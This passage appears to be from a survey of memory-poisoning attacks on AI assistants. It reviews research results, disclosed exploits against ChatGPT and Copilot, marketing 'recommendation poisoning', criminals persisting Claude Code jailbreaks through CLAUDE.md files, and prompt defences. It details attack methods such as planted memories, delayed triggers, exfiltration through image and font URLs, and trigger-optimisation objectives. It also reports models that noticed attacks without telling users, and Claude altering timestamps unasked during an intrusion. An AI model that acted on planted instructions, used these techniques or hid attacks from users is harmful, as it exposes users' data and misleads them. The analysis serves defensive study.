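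These rates can be multiplied because each one covers only the memories that survived the previous stage. Multiplying rates from separate experiments can mislead, because wording that helps at one stage may hurt at another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this with four existing attacks on four memory systems. Adding phrases that made the planted text easier to retrieve lowered the share written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems also reworded what they stored, which lowered retrieval from 93.1% to 77.9%. When Zang and colleagues tuned an attack for all the stages together, it steered the agent 19.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier attack.

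### A test with 700 planted memories

Pulipaka and colleagues assembled 700 pairs, each with a document, such as a news article, court filing, email or piece of code, and a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. In 500 pairs the memory was what they call a behavior goal, meaning a preference, belief or personal fact, such as that the user distrusts a restaurant chain or has diabetes. In the other 200 it was an action goal, which reads like a working habit but would make an agent do harm, such as sending backups to storage the attacker controls.

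Every document used the same wrapper text, and only the false memory changed. One language model proposed wordings and, in a second role, reviewed the failures. The researchers then tested the best candidates on two older Claude models to choose among them. None of the models used in this process was among the six in the final test.

The table gives the share of goals that got into memory, then the share that affected a related later conversation. For the last two columns, another model selected the memories. Pulipaka and colleagues give those end-to-end rates for five of the six models.

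| Model | Behavior goals, model writes | Behavior goals, summarizer writes | Action goals, model writes | Action goals, summarizer writes | End to end, behavior | End to end, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
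| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% | – | – |

The end-to-end columns use 100 goals each, and writing rates on those goals differ from those in the earlier columns. For example, GPT-5.4 stored 81% of the related action goals, compared with 97% in the earlier columns. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and behavior goals, multiplying the rates of the separately measured stages gives about 40%, while following the same memories from start to finish gave 52%.

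The wording of the attack matters. When a cruder version put the false memory in an invented user review, the two GPT models stored fewer than 5% of the behavior goals and Claude stored none, but Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek still stored 62% to 79%.

A separate summarizer made it harder to plant a memory, since the claim had to get past two models. When the researchers ran the same transcripts through five summarizers, the share of planted memories that got through ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table's results come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, so a product with a stricter summarizer could block considerably more planted memories.

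The rates also depend on the software around the model. The researchers copied how each product presents documents and memories, relying partly on leaked system prompts. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted memories when it ran in a setup modeled on Claude's or Gemini's.

To check that the copies were realistic, the researchers repeated 25 attacks by hand on each of three live websites. The false memory was stored in 24 cases on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 on Kimi K2.6. All the attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, which is why Claude's result can be so much higher than in the table. The check measured only whether the memory was stored, and at that stage successes in the copies usually carried over to the real products.

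### Related and unrelated questions

The user's later questions affect how much a planted memory steers the conversation more than the choice of model does. Half of the later conversations in the study touched on the memory's subject, though an automated check removed those that came too close to revealing the memory. The other half were unrelated to the subject.

For behavior goals, the selecting model chose the planted memory in 90% to 95% of related conversations and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. When the memory reached the model, it affected 42% to 85% of related conversations and at most 6% of unrelated ones. End to end, planted behavior succeeded in at most 1% of unrelated conversations, and planted actions succeeded in at most 5% of unrelated tasks.

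Pulipaka and colleagues' explanation is that a planted memory works when it resembles useful context. An invented health condition looks like something a considerate assistant should take into account, and models often treated it as a firm constraint. A favorite brand fits easily into an answer about shopping but not into one about grammar.

Similarity search is less selective. When it returned five memories out of 40 to 60, it included the planted action in at least 98% of unrelated tasks, because requests to an agent and planted working habits use similar language. The researchers estimate that planted actions would then succeed in 27.5% of unrelated tasks for Gemini. This is probably too high, because the estimate takes the rate at which Gemini acted on about a dozen memories that the selecting model had judged relevant and applies it to all the stored ones. When the researchers gave Gemini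 every memory, the measured success rate was 7%.

A model that usually refuses to store a planted memory can still act on one that is already stored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the action goals, but when the researchers put such memories directly in its store, it acted on 60% of them in related tasks. Memories that would send private data to an attacker were among the hardest to plant, yet every model followed them more often than any other kind. A model may reject an instruction in a document but accept the same words as a note about what its user wants.

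### Four ways into memory

The recipe page contained an explicit instruction to remember something, but attackers have other options. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways agents write long-term memory.

An agent may save a memory because it is explicitly told to, or because of a standing rule in its system prompt, such as one to save anything useful about the user. It may summarize a conversation that ends or gets too long, a step called compaction that also causes trouble for signed histories. Some agents save the steps of a finished task as a skill they can reuse. Only an explicit instruction fixes the exact words to store. In the other cases the model decides what to keep, so the attacker can supply something that seems worth keeping without including a command.

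Dash and colleagues trace the danger to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which doesn't reliably separate instructions from data and can lose track of which source a passage came from. Two are in the prompts. The rule about what to save is often vague, and the compaction prompt typically doesn't ask the model to treat outside text differently. The other five are in the surrounding software. It mixes the user's messages, web pages and old memories in one context, and typically saves memories without checking them. An attacker can trigger compaction with a long enough document. Nothing inspects new skills, and an agent that refines its skills after each use may treat a planted step as proven because it ran without an error.

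The researchers built six kinds of attack on these weaknesses and tested them on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They checked whether the agent had stored the planted instruction, then asked it a question on a related subject in a new session. The table gives the share of attacks whose instruction was stored, and the share whose instruction was stored and then affected the later session. The second share is the product of the study's two rates.

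| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, stored and followed | Hermes, stored | Hermes, stored and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| A command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| A claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| A plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
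| An invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| A harmful step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

Both agents ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, so the differences between them come from the software and its prompts. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to call a search tool, so how often a planted memory is stored there is a poor measure of the danger. The command that waits for the user's agreement was stored in more than two-thirds of cases, but fewer than one in ten went on to affect the later session.

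Like Microsoft's Context Compliance Attack, that command depends on an ordinary "yes" in the user's turn. The difference is that the victim, not the attacker, supplies the "yes" and means something else by it, so the memory write appears to have the user's approval.

The test covered 3,240 cases but only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the planted text in a block labeled as untrusted outside data, instead of letting a tool fetch it. A real agent might not get that warning.

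### Memories that multiply

It takes more than one follow-up session to see whether a planted memory fades, persists or spreads. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through runs of 3 to 60 tasks involving email, travel, banking and Slack. Every task began with an empty context plus whatever the memory system retrieved. The researchers added the attacker's text to one tool result, normally in the first task, and didn't interfere again. The attacker wanted the agent to take a specific action in later tasks, such as sending a certain email or transferring $10.

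The comparison covers five open-source memory systems, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of facts, Letta always keeps some memories in the agent's context and searches for others, Mem0 extracts facts, and Memora links facts to records of the sessions they came from. The table shows results from runs within one type of work. Another model had refined the attack text for each memory system in a separate practice environment.

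| Memory system | Attack worked in the task where it was planted | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks it steered | Runs with at least one steered task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

On Graphiti, the attack almost never worked immediately, but it steered a later task in 30% of runs. Graphiti would have scored very well on a test that ended with the first session.

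Each later task gives the planted memory another chance to steer the model, much as regenerating gives a jailbreaker another reply. In both cases, the odds vary a great deal. If every later task had been equally vulnerable, the rates for A-MEM and Letta would have produced at least one steered task in about 95% of runs. Instead, 71% of A-MEM runs and 51% of Letta runs had one. In Letta, the attack seems to have steered either most of the tasks in a run or none of them, which fits a design where some memories appear in every session.

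Planted content can also spread to new memory entries. If an agent retrieves the false instruction and acts on it, the memory system records that session, creating an entry that shows the agent following the instruction. Yang and colleagues tracked this by separating entries written at the time of the attack from entries that picked up the content later. Among tasks that retrieved any planted content, the later entries supplied at least part of it in 37% to 63% of tasks with refined attack text and 18% to 40% with the original text.

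The researchers suggest that several matching memories make an instruction look like established practice. This is plausible, but the numbers don't prove it, since a more persuasive instruction is followed more often and so leaves more copies. Either way, deleting the original entry may not remove the attack.

A planted memory has less effect when the agent's memory already holds many other conversations. In another test, the team first loaded about 48 ordinary conversations into memory, then ran tasks that switched between the four types of work. The attack steered at most 5.3% of later tasks on any system. It had no effect on Letta, where only 7.9% of later tasks retrieved the planted memory. It still steered at least one task in 45% of runs on Memora and 31% on A-MEM. Results from nearly empty memories therefore probably overstate how often a planted memory affects a long-standing user,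 though a rare effect can still be costly when the agent is sending money.

### Memory that rewrites what it stores

Many memory systems save only what seems important and paraphrase it, which can defeat an attack that depends on an exact phrase. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that use a trigger, an unusual phrase meant to make the system retrieve a false memory whenever a later question contains that phrase. When a personal assistant's memory stored text word for word, joining a trigger to a false claim succeeded 91% of the time. It never succeeded in the memory system Mem0, which often dropped the trigger as noise or saved the trigger and the claim as separate memories.

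The MemPoison attack gets around this in two ways. It puts the trigger and the claim in a single sentence where each depends on the other, so the system is more likely to keep them together. It also makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organization, because models that summarize text tend to copy names exactly.

An automated search then picks a trigger that similarity search can find. Let *E*(*s*ᵢ) be the embedding of one of *B* sample sentences containing the trigger, μ the average of those embeddings, and *c*₁ to *c*_N the centers of clusters of ordinary text. The search tries to make two quantities small:

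*L*_conc = (1/*B*) Σᵢ ‖*E*(*s*ᵢ) − μ‖²

*L*_iso = (1/*BN*) Σᵢ Σₙ max(0, δ − ‖*E*(*s*ᵢ) − *c*ₙ‖)

Reducing *L*_conc pulls all sentences containing the trigger close together, so a later question containing it lands near the stored memory. Reducing *L*_iso keeps those sentences at least a distance δ from ordinary text, so other questions don't retrieve the memory and reveal the attack.

With one planted memory among 2,000 harmless ones, the attack succeeded 77% to 95% of the time across three memory systems and three kinds of assistant. Two earlier methods reached at most 31%. On Mem0, a false claim with no trigger was stored 97% of the time but never affected the answers to the test questions, consistent with the larger study's low rates for unrelated questions. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, followed the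 planted memory 82% to 89% of the time on Mem0.

Retrieval of the planted memory stayed above 95% even when Wang and colleagues raised the number of harmless memories to 7,000. A question containing the trigger is closer to the planted memory than to anything else, whereas Yang's planted instructions had to compete with everything else that might suit the next task. But the attack only works if somebody brings the trigger into the later conversation. Few users would type it themselves, so the attacker would normally have to hide it in a second document that the victim opens.

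### One name for different measures

Three of these papers report an attack success rate, but they define it differently. Dash and colleagues count the share of attacks that got into memory, whether or not they affected anything later. Yang and colleagues measure success in the session where the text was planted, before memory plays any part, and report later effects under other names. Wang and colleagues measure success over the whole attack, but only for questions that contain the trigger.

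The 67.9% for one attack on OpenClaw and the 95% for MemPoison on Mem0 can't be compared directly. The 67.9% is most comparable to the writing rate reported by Pulipaka and colleagues, and the 95% to their end-to-end rate, though their later questions contained no trigger and only shared a subject with the memory.

The papers also define "retrieval" differently. Dash and colleagues count a retrieval as successful only if the memory changed what the agent did, while the other teams measure retrieval and its effect on the agent separately. A combined measure hides the common case in which a memory is retrieved but the agent doesn't act on it. In one of Yang's tests, with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the planted content in every later task, but the agent acted on it in 15% of them.

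### What the tests assume about the attacker and the victim

All the rates here are measured after the victim's assistant has read the planted text, so they leave out the chance that the intended person opens the right page. That chance may be small for a particular target. An attacker who wants to promote a product doesn't need a particular target and can wait for anyone to open the page.

Pulipaka's and Dash's attackers can't see the victim's memory or take part in later conversations. They only have to guess what subject the victim will raise. Yang's refined attacks assume a better-equipped attacker, because the model that wrote them had a description of the memory system and a practice environment. These attacks also usually arrived in the first task. When the same text arrived halfway through a run, it steered 32% of A-MEM's later tasks instead of 44%.

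Wang and colleagues planted their memory by talking to the agent. If a team shares an assistant, an outsider can do this by taking over one member's account. With a private assistant, the outsider would have to put the same sentence in a web page or document, where the assistant may be less likely to accept it.

The simulated victims don't open the memory settings, correct false memories or object to odd answers, and Pulipaka and colleagues say they didn't systematically test review or deletion by users. Some attacks would be easy to notice. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a planted memory, it typically began its reply by saying it had saved a memory, which would be strange after a question about a court filing. When it rejected one, it often warned the user about the hidden instruction. GPT-5.5 and Kimi sometimes recognized the attack in their private reasoning but answered the question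 without telling the user.

Real people would probably notice some false memories much sooner than others. Someone who doesn't have diabetes is likely to ask why their assistant keeps planning meals for it, but they have little reason to question a recommendation for a grocer.

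## Which memory attacks have worked on released assistants?

Security researchers have planted false memories in the public versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot assistants. They rarely report how often an attack works, but they describe how the false memory got in and what the company fixed afterward.

### ChatGPT in 2024

Soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a stranger could write to it through a document. His post *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how an attacker could write to the memory through a document in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image or a web page.

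The Google document contained a list of false facts. When Rehberger referred to the document in a chat, ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory and then used these memories in a new conversation. Rehberger could add dozens of entries at once this way, or delete all the user's memories. The main warning was a small "Memory updated" notice above the reply, which the user could click to see the change.

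The web page was harder to use because ChatGPT read it but at first refused to call the memory tool. Rehberger got around this either by having the page request an image before the memory or by making the instruction take effect only after a later message from the user. Both methods worked only some of the time. Rehberger concluded that OpenAI was relying on a model's judgment, since different wording was enough to get past the refusal. A fixed rule in the software could instead have disabled the memory tool once ChatGPT had read outside text.

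Rehberger reported this in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because outsiders could alter data stored in a user's profile.

In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a more alarming demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the victim asked ChatGPT's Mac app about a web page, hidden text on the page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to spy on the user. In every later chat, ChatGPT added an invisible image to its replies. The image's address pointed to Rehberger's server and contained text from the conversation, so the server received that text whenever the app tried to load the image.

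Rehberger first reported leaks through images in April 2023. OpenAI responded that December by checking image addresses, but only in the web version. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps later came out with the same weakness. Memory made the leak much more serious because a malicious page could keep stealing data from new chats, not just the one in which somebody opened it, until the user found and deleted the memory entry.

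In September 2024, OpenAI stopped its Mac app from sending data to attackers through images. Attackers could still plant false memories through web pages and documents. The false memory that the cook prefers a particular grocer would have worked just as well after the update, because that attack doesn't require sending anything to the attacker.

### ZombieAgent

By September 2025, OpenAI had placed more limits on what ChatGPT could do with memory and links. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes three of them:

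- ChatGPT could open a link only exactly as supplied, so it couldn't attach private data to the address.
- After using a connector, such as the one that reads Gmail, it couldn't use memory in the same chat.
- It couldn't open an attacker's link that was stored in memory.

Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, got around all three. The attack begins when the victim gives ChatGPT a file containing hidden instructions. ChatGPT then stores two rules. The first is to look for an email with a particular subject line whenever the user sends a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The second is to save any sensitive information the user mentions.

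The memory contained no link, so the limit on stored links didn't apply. The separation between connectors and memory stopped ChatGPT from going from Gmail to memory, but ChatGPT could still read its memories first and then open Gmail. The email supplied a long list of links, one for each letter and digit at each position. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen information by opening the matching links in order, without having to change an address.

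An attacker who stores a pointer to an email, rather than the full instruction, could presumably also change what ChatGPT does by sending another email with the same subject line, without getting the victim to open a second file.

ChatGPT opened the links from OpenAI's servers before the user had seen a reply. In another demonstration, Radware altered a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. That attack didn't need Gmail or a way to send data out. The report also describes an email attack that doesn't depend on memory. It collects addresses from one inbox and sends the same message to them.

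Radware reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, through Bugcrowd, which receives such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware says an improved version succeeded 100% of the time, but doesn't say how many trials it ran. It also doesn't explain what OpenAI changed, so it's unclear whether a shared file can still plant a false fact. Radware has a commercial interest because it sells protection for AI agents, but Bugcrowd's reproduction makes its main claim more credible.

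### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Rehberger found similar problems in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, which can read a user's email, chats and shared documents. Microsoft had added memory in 2025 and switched it on by default. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger describes a document that made Copilot save a memory that its user was 102 years old and preferred replies in Mandarin Chinese. Copilot then answered English questions in Mandarin. A document could also make Copilot delete memories, which would let an attacker remove evidence of the attack or the user's own preferences.

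A more serious attack used a biography of Albert Einstein with an instruction hidden in the middle. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one, then asked whether it was helpful. The hidden instruction was to write to memory after the user replied, and either "yes" or "no" would trigger this. Dash and colleagues later tested a similar delayed command on OpenClaw and Hermes.

The new memory was an instruction for Copilot to show any password or code on a small web page inside the chat. Copilot removed ordinary image tags from these pages but let them load fonts from outside servers, so the instruction included loading a font from Rehberger's server with the password in the font's address. Copilot opened the page preview without a click, and the browser sent the password to the server when it requested the font.

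Microsoft fixed the two parts of this attack in the opposite order from OpenAI. It reported the memory flaws as fixed in December 2025 and finished blocking the font route on March 5, 2026. Between those dates, an attacker could still use a malicious document to steal data during a single chat. Rehberger thinks the memory fix consists of more model training and filters on incoming content. These measures can make attacks fail more often, but they don't guarantee that a document can't write to memory.

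The public catalog of software vulnerabilities lists the flaws as CVE-2026-24299. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), Microsoft rated the problem critical, while the standard severity formula gave it 5.3 out of 10. The formula recorded a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, so the score reflects stolen information but not false memories. A security team that prioritizes its work by these scores would give no extra weight to a changed memory, even though the change makes the leak persist.

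Investigating afterward would also have been difficult. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory created no entries in its audit log. An employee might see the small "Memory updated" notice, but their company's security staff couldn't search that log to find who else had been affected.

Rehberger also used uploaded files to write memories in the consumer version of Copilot, a flaw Microsoft reported as fixed on December 6, 2025. In a separate demonstration, the Copilot built into the Edge browser read a user's stored memories and put them in the address of a page it opened on Rehberger's server. Rehberger isn't sure the two flaws existed at the same time, so a memory that kept leaking later chats, like the one in the business version, may never have been possible in the consumer version.

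### Links that fill in the user's prompt

A link can open an assistant with a message already in the text box. Websites use such links for buttons that offer to summarize an article, and people use them to share prompts. Security reports often call these messages "pre-filled prompts", but they are user messages, not response prefills.

An outsider who puts text in a link has an advantage over someone who hides it in a web page, because the link's text enters the conversation as the user's own request. If the product clearly labels outside material, the model has some reason to distrust an instruction in a page. But when text from a link asks the assistant to remember something, the model has little way to distinguish it from a real request by the account's owner.

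The victim may still have to press Enter, depending on the product. *Reprompt* (2026), a report from the data security company Varonis, found that Copilot Personal, the consumer version, ran the message as soon as the page loaded, so one click on a genuine Microsoft link was enough to start the attack.

Reprompt stole memories and other personal data but didn't plant anything. A Copilot safeguard removed private information from web requests, but only from the first one, so the attacker's message told Copilot to do everything twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first request and sent it in the second. The attacker's server then replied with new instructions that asked, one after another, for details such as the user's location and the subject of their last conversation. These exchanges continued even if the victim closed the tab.

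Microsoft fixed Reprompt in its January 2026 security update, according to iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack*. Reprompt didn't affect the business version of Copilot, but in June Varonis announced SearchLeak, a similar attack on Copilot's enterprise search.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another way to make a link run by itself. It says that an ordinary link only fills in Copilot's text box, which differs from Varonis' account of Reprompt. Microsoft may have changed this behavior between the two reports. The CoSnitch attack added an undocumented setting to the link, which made the message send automatically. The researchers found the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why links could not do this. Copilot listed settings that it said Microsoft had disabled, and one of them still worked.

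A message sent this way could make Copilot read connected services such as Gmail and send the results to an outside server. Varonis says it could also make Copilot write to memory. Varonis used a different route for its detailed memory demonstration, in which the user asked Copilot to summarize a web page containing hidden instructions. Copilot saved the attacker's text to memory and returned an ordinary summary. In one example, the attacker planted the claim that a known software flaw posed no risk, which could lead someone to put off an important update.

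Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, the same month Microsoft said it had fixed the memory flaw that Rehberger found in the consumer version. Rehberger had used uploaded files and Varonis used a web page, so the earlier fix may not have covered both. Microsoft released patches for CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) on August 18, 2026.

After somebody breaks into an account, companies often change the password, sign out everywhere or set up a device again. These steps don't remove a planted memory because they don't change what the assistant has stored. The Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* says customers don't need to do anything to fix the flaw, but a patch that blocks new attacks would not necessarily delete memories planted earlier. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability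 (CoSnitch)*, an advisory from the country's computer emergency team, more cautiously tells users to check Copilot's memory and remove suspicious entries.

Some assistants can also pick up a false memory from a single email. In July, Antipov (2026) reported on MEMGHOST, an attack against OpenClaw, in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions stored the false information in 49% of cases.

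### Companies that plant recommendations

The main evidence of outsiders trying memory attacks on real users involves marketing. Microsoft's security researchers found companies putting memory instructions behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens an assistant with a message that asks it to summarize the page, and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

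The researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, law and food. Some of the companies ran recipe sites, so the example of the cook and the grocer is close to what companies have attempted. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of marketing copy, with product features and selling points.

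Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package with ready-made code for the buttons and a web page that builds the links. Promoters advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory", much as search engine optimization tries to raise a site's position in search results. A company can adopt the technique by installing a plugin, even if no one there knows how prompt injection works.

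Microsoft published searches to help its customers find such links. They look for web addresses of AI assistants combined with words such as "remember", "trusted" and "citation". These searches would miss a prompt that used different words, and a review of email traffic would miss buttons whose links nobody had emailed. The number of companies doing this could therefore be much higher than 31, though Microsoft's data can't show by how much.

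The 50 prompts are attempted attacks, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the message, or whether any recommendation changed. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported in Copilot. Its most dramatic example is a hypothetical one in which a finance chief signs a contract worth millions after a poisoned recommendation.

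Some attempts may still work. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, planted preferences often affected later conversations on the same subject. A company loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, so the button could be worthwhile even with a low success rate. Visitors asked for a summary and did not knowingly agree to a promotional memory, though some may consider it harmless.

By contrast, there is no public evidence that criminals used the researchers' Copilot attacks. STAR Labs lists CVE-2026-24299 as not exploited, Varonis says it has seen no use of CoSnitch, and iTnews knew of no reports that anyone had exploited Reprompt. But a successful memory attack could easily have gone unnoticed, because business customers had no audit log of memory changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot and, according to Varonis, a memory write in Copilot Personal produced no record that security software would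 flag.

### Users who save their own instructions

An attacker can also use stored instructions in their own account so they don't have to jailbreak the model again in every session. The best-documented cases involve Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. At the start of each session, it loads the file CLAUDE.md from the project's folder. Developers use this file to describe the project and set coding standards. It works much like persistent memory, except that the user can write every word.

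Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services.

The criminal's CLAUDE.md file contained a cover story that the work was security testing under official support contracts. Each session therefore began with a false justification in the model's context. The file also listed attack methods and explained which targets to prioritize. Anthropic describes the file as a guide to the user's preferences and says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. The company banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners.

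A later case gives clearer evidence of what a project file can do after a refusal. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies and gained access to tax records, patient files and other data. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) draws on records that investigators recovered from the attacker's servers. The records contained 1,088 prompts, which led AI to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

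Claude at first refused requests that it recognized as hacking. The attacker then pasted a long cheat sheet into CLAUDE.md. It covered penetration testing, the authorized practice of breaking into systems to find weaknesses. Later sessions loaded the file automatically, so the attacker didn't have to repeat the jailbreak. After gaining full control of a civil registry server, Claude copied protected password data and altered timestamps without being specifically asked to. Check Point considers these actions consistent with the techniques in the file.

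In Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an Anthropic representative said the hacker had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked. The two explanations are compatible, since repeated attempts could have produced the first success and the file could have carried it into later sessions. But nobody has published a comparison of the same requests with and without the file, so how much it contributed is unknown. Anthropic banned the user accounts involved and said that Claude Opus 4.6 included probes that could disrupt such misuse.

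Other criminals have tried to turn the method into a product. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found a packaged jailbreak for Claude Code on criminal forums, built around a CLAUDE.md file that redefines the agent's role. Its promoters posted screenshots that supposedly showed it writing malware to control other people's computers, but screenshots in an advertisement are weak evidence. The same digest quotes forum users complaining that copy-and-paste jailbreaks for Claude had become hard to find, which could explain the interest in project files.

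Saved instructions can also help an attacker without serving as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that automated much of its work with Claude, from phishing to rebuilding malware that security products had detected. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The human operator stepped in mostly to edit Claude Code skills, the saved instructions that drove these workflows. Anthropic doesn't say that the skills helped overcome refusals. They may have been valuable mainly because they saved the operator from explaining the same task again, which is also why honest developers use them.

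An outsider can also use project files to attack other developers. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* explains that anyone who copies a shared project can also get its Claude Code settings. Check Point demonstrated that a malicious settings file could run commands on the developer's computer. Another version sent the developer's access key to an attacker before Claude Code had asked whether to trust the project. These attacks exploited the software around the model, so they didn't need to change the model's behavior. The two flaws that received CVE identifiers now have patches.

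## Which defences protect memory, and what do they cost?

A defense can act when the assistant saves a planted memory, retrieves it or uses it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts existing defenses in much the same way. If a recipe page contains text meant to make the assistant remember a certain grocer as the user's favorite, the product could refuse to save the preference, record that it came from a web page, leave it out of later conversations, or let the assistant suggest the grocer but not place an order there. Any of these defenses can also hinder a cook who does want the assistant to remember something from a page.

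### Instructions about what to save

The easiest defence to add is a few more lines in the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four prompt-based defences on models that write their own memories. The first, plain instructions, told the model to treat requests inside documents as untrusted data, and not to change memory because of a document unless the user confirmed the change. For the second, optimised instructions, another language model studied the failures and revised the wording over many rounds. The training examples included genuine requests to save something, so instructions that blocked every write would have scored badly. The third, spotlighting, put markers around each document and a reminder after it. The fourth combined spotlighting with the plain instructions.

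The researchers tested each defence against their original attack, then against an adaptive attack that had access to the defended prompt and searched for better wording. The table gives the share of planted preferences, beliefs and personal facts that got into memory, first for the original attack, then for the adaptive one.

| Model | Plain instructions | Optimized instructions | Spotlighting | Spotlighting and plain instructions |
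|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

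A few plain lines were enough to protect Gemini, which had stored 88.6% of these memories without them, but did almost nothing for the GPT models. The optimized instructions held both attacks at zero on Claude and Gemini. On Kimi they cut the rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the adaptive attack brought it back up to 64.6%. (For DeepSeek under the adaptive attack, the paper gives 21.8% in one place and 25.2% in another.)

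This may be because the optimized instructions describe the known attack in some detail, including where it usually appears in a document and how it changes the subject. An attacker who knows this can write an attack that doesn't fit the description. Spotlighting relies less on wording, and the adaptive attack was no more successful against it on Kimi. But spotlighting failed on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, so a company would have to test each defense on its own model, and presumably test again when the model changes.

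The optimized instructions also tell the model not to mention an injected request. This keeps replies tidy, but the user doesn't find out that the document contained an attack.

To check that ordinary saving still worked, the researchers sent 70 direct requests to remember something to each of the six models, under both the plain and optimized instructions. The models called the memory tool in 839 of 840 cases, and what they saved matched the request 95.1% of the time. In most mismatches, the model left out details. None of the requests came with a document, so the check doesn't cover a user who uploads a contract and asks the assistant to remember its deadline. It also doesn't test spotlighting, which has nothing to mark when there is no document.

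### Scanning documents first

A product can have a separate model scan each document before the assistant reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues had their scanner report whether a document contained injected instructions and quote where they began and ended, so that software could cut them out. If a scanner can't locate the instructions, the product has to discard the whole document.

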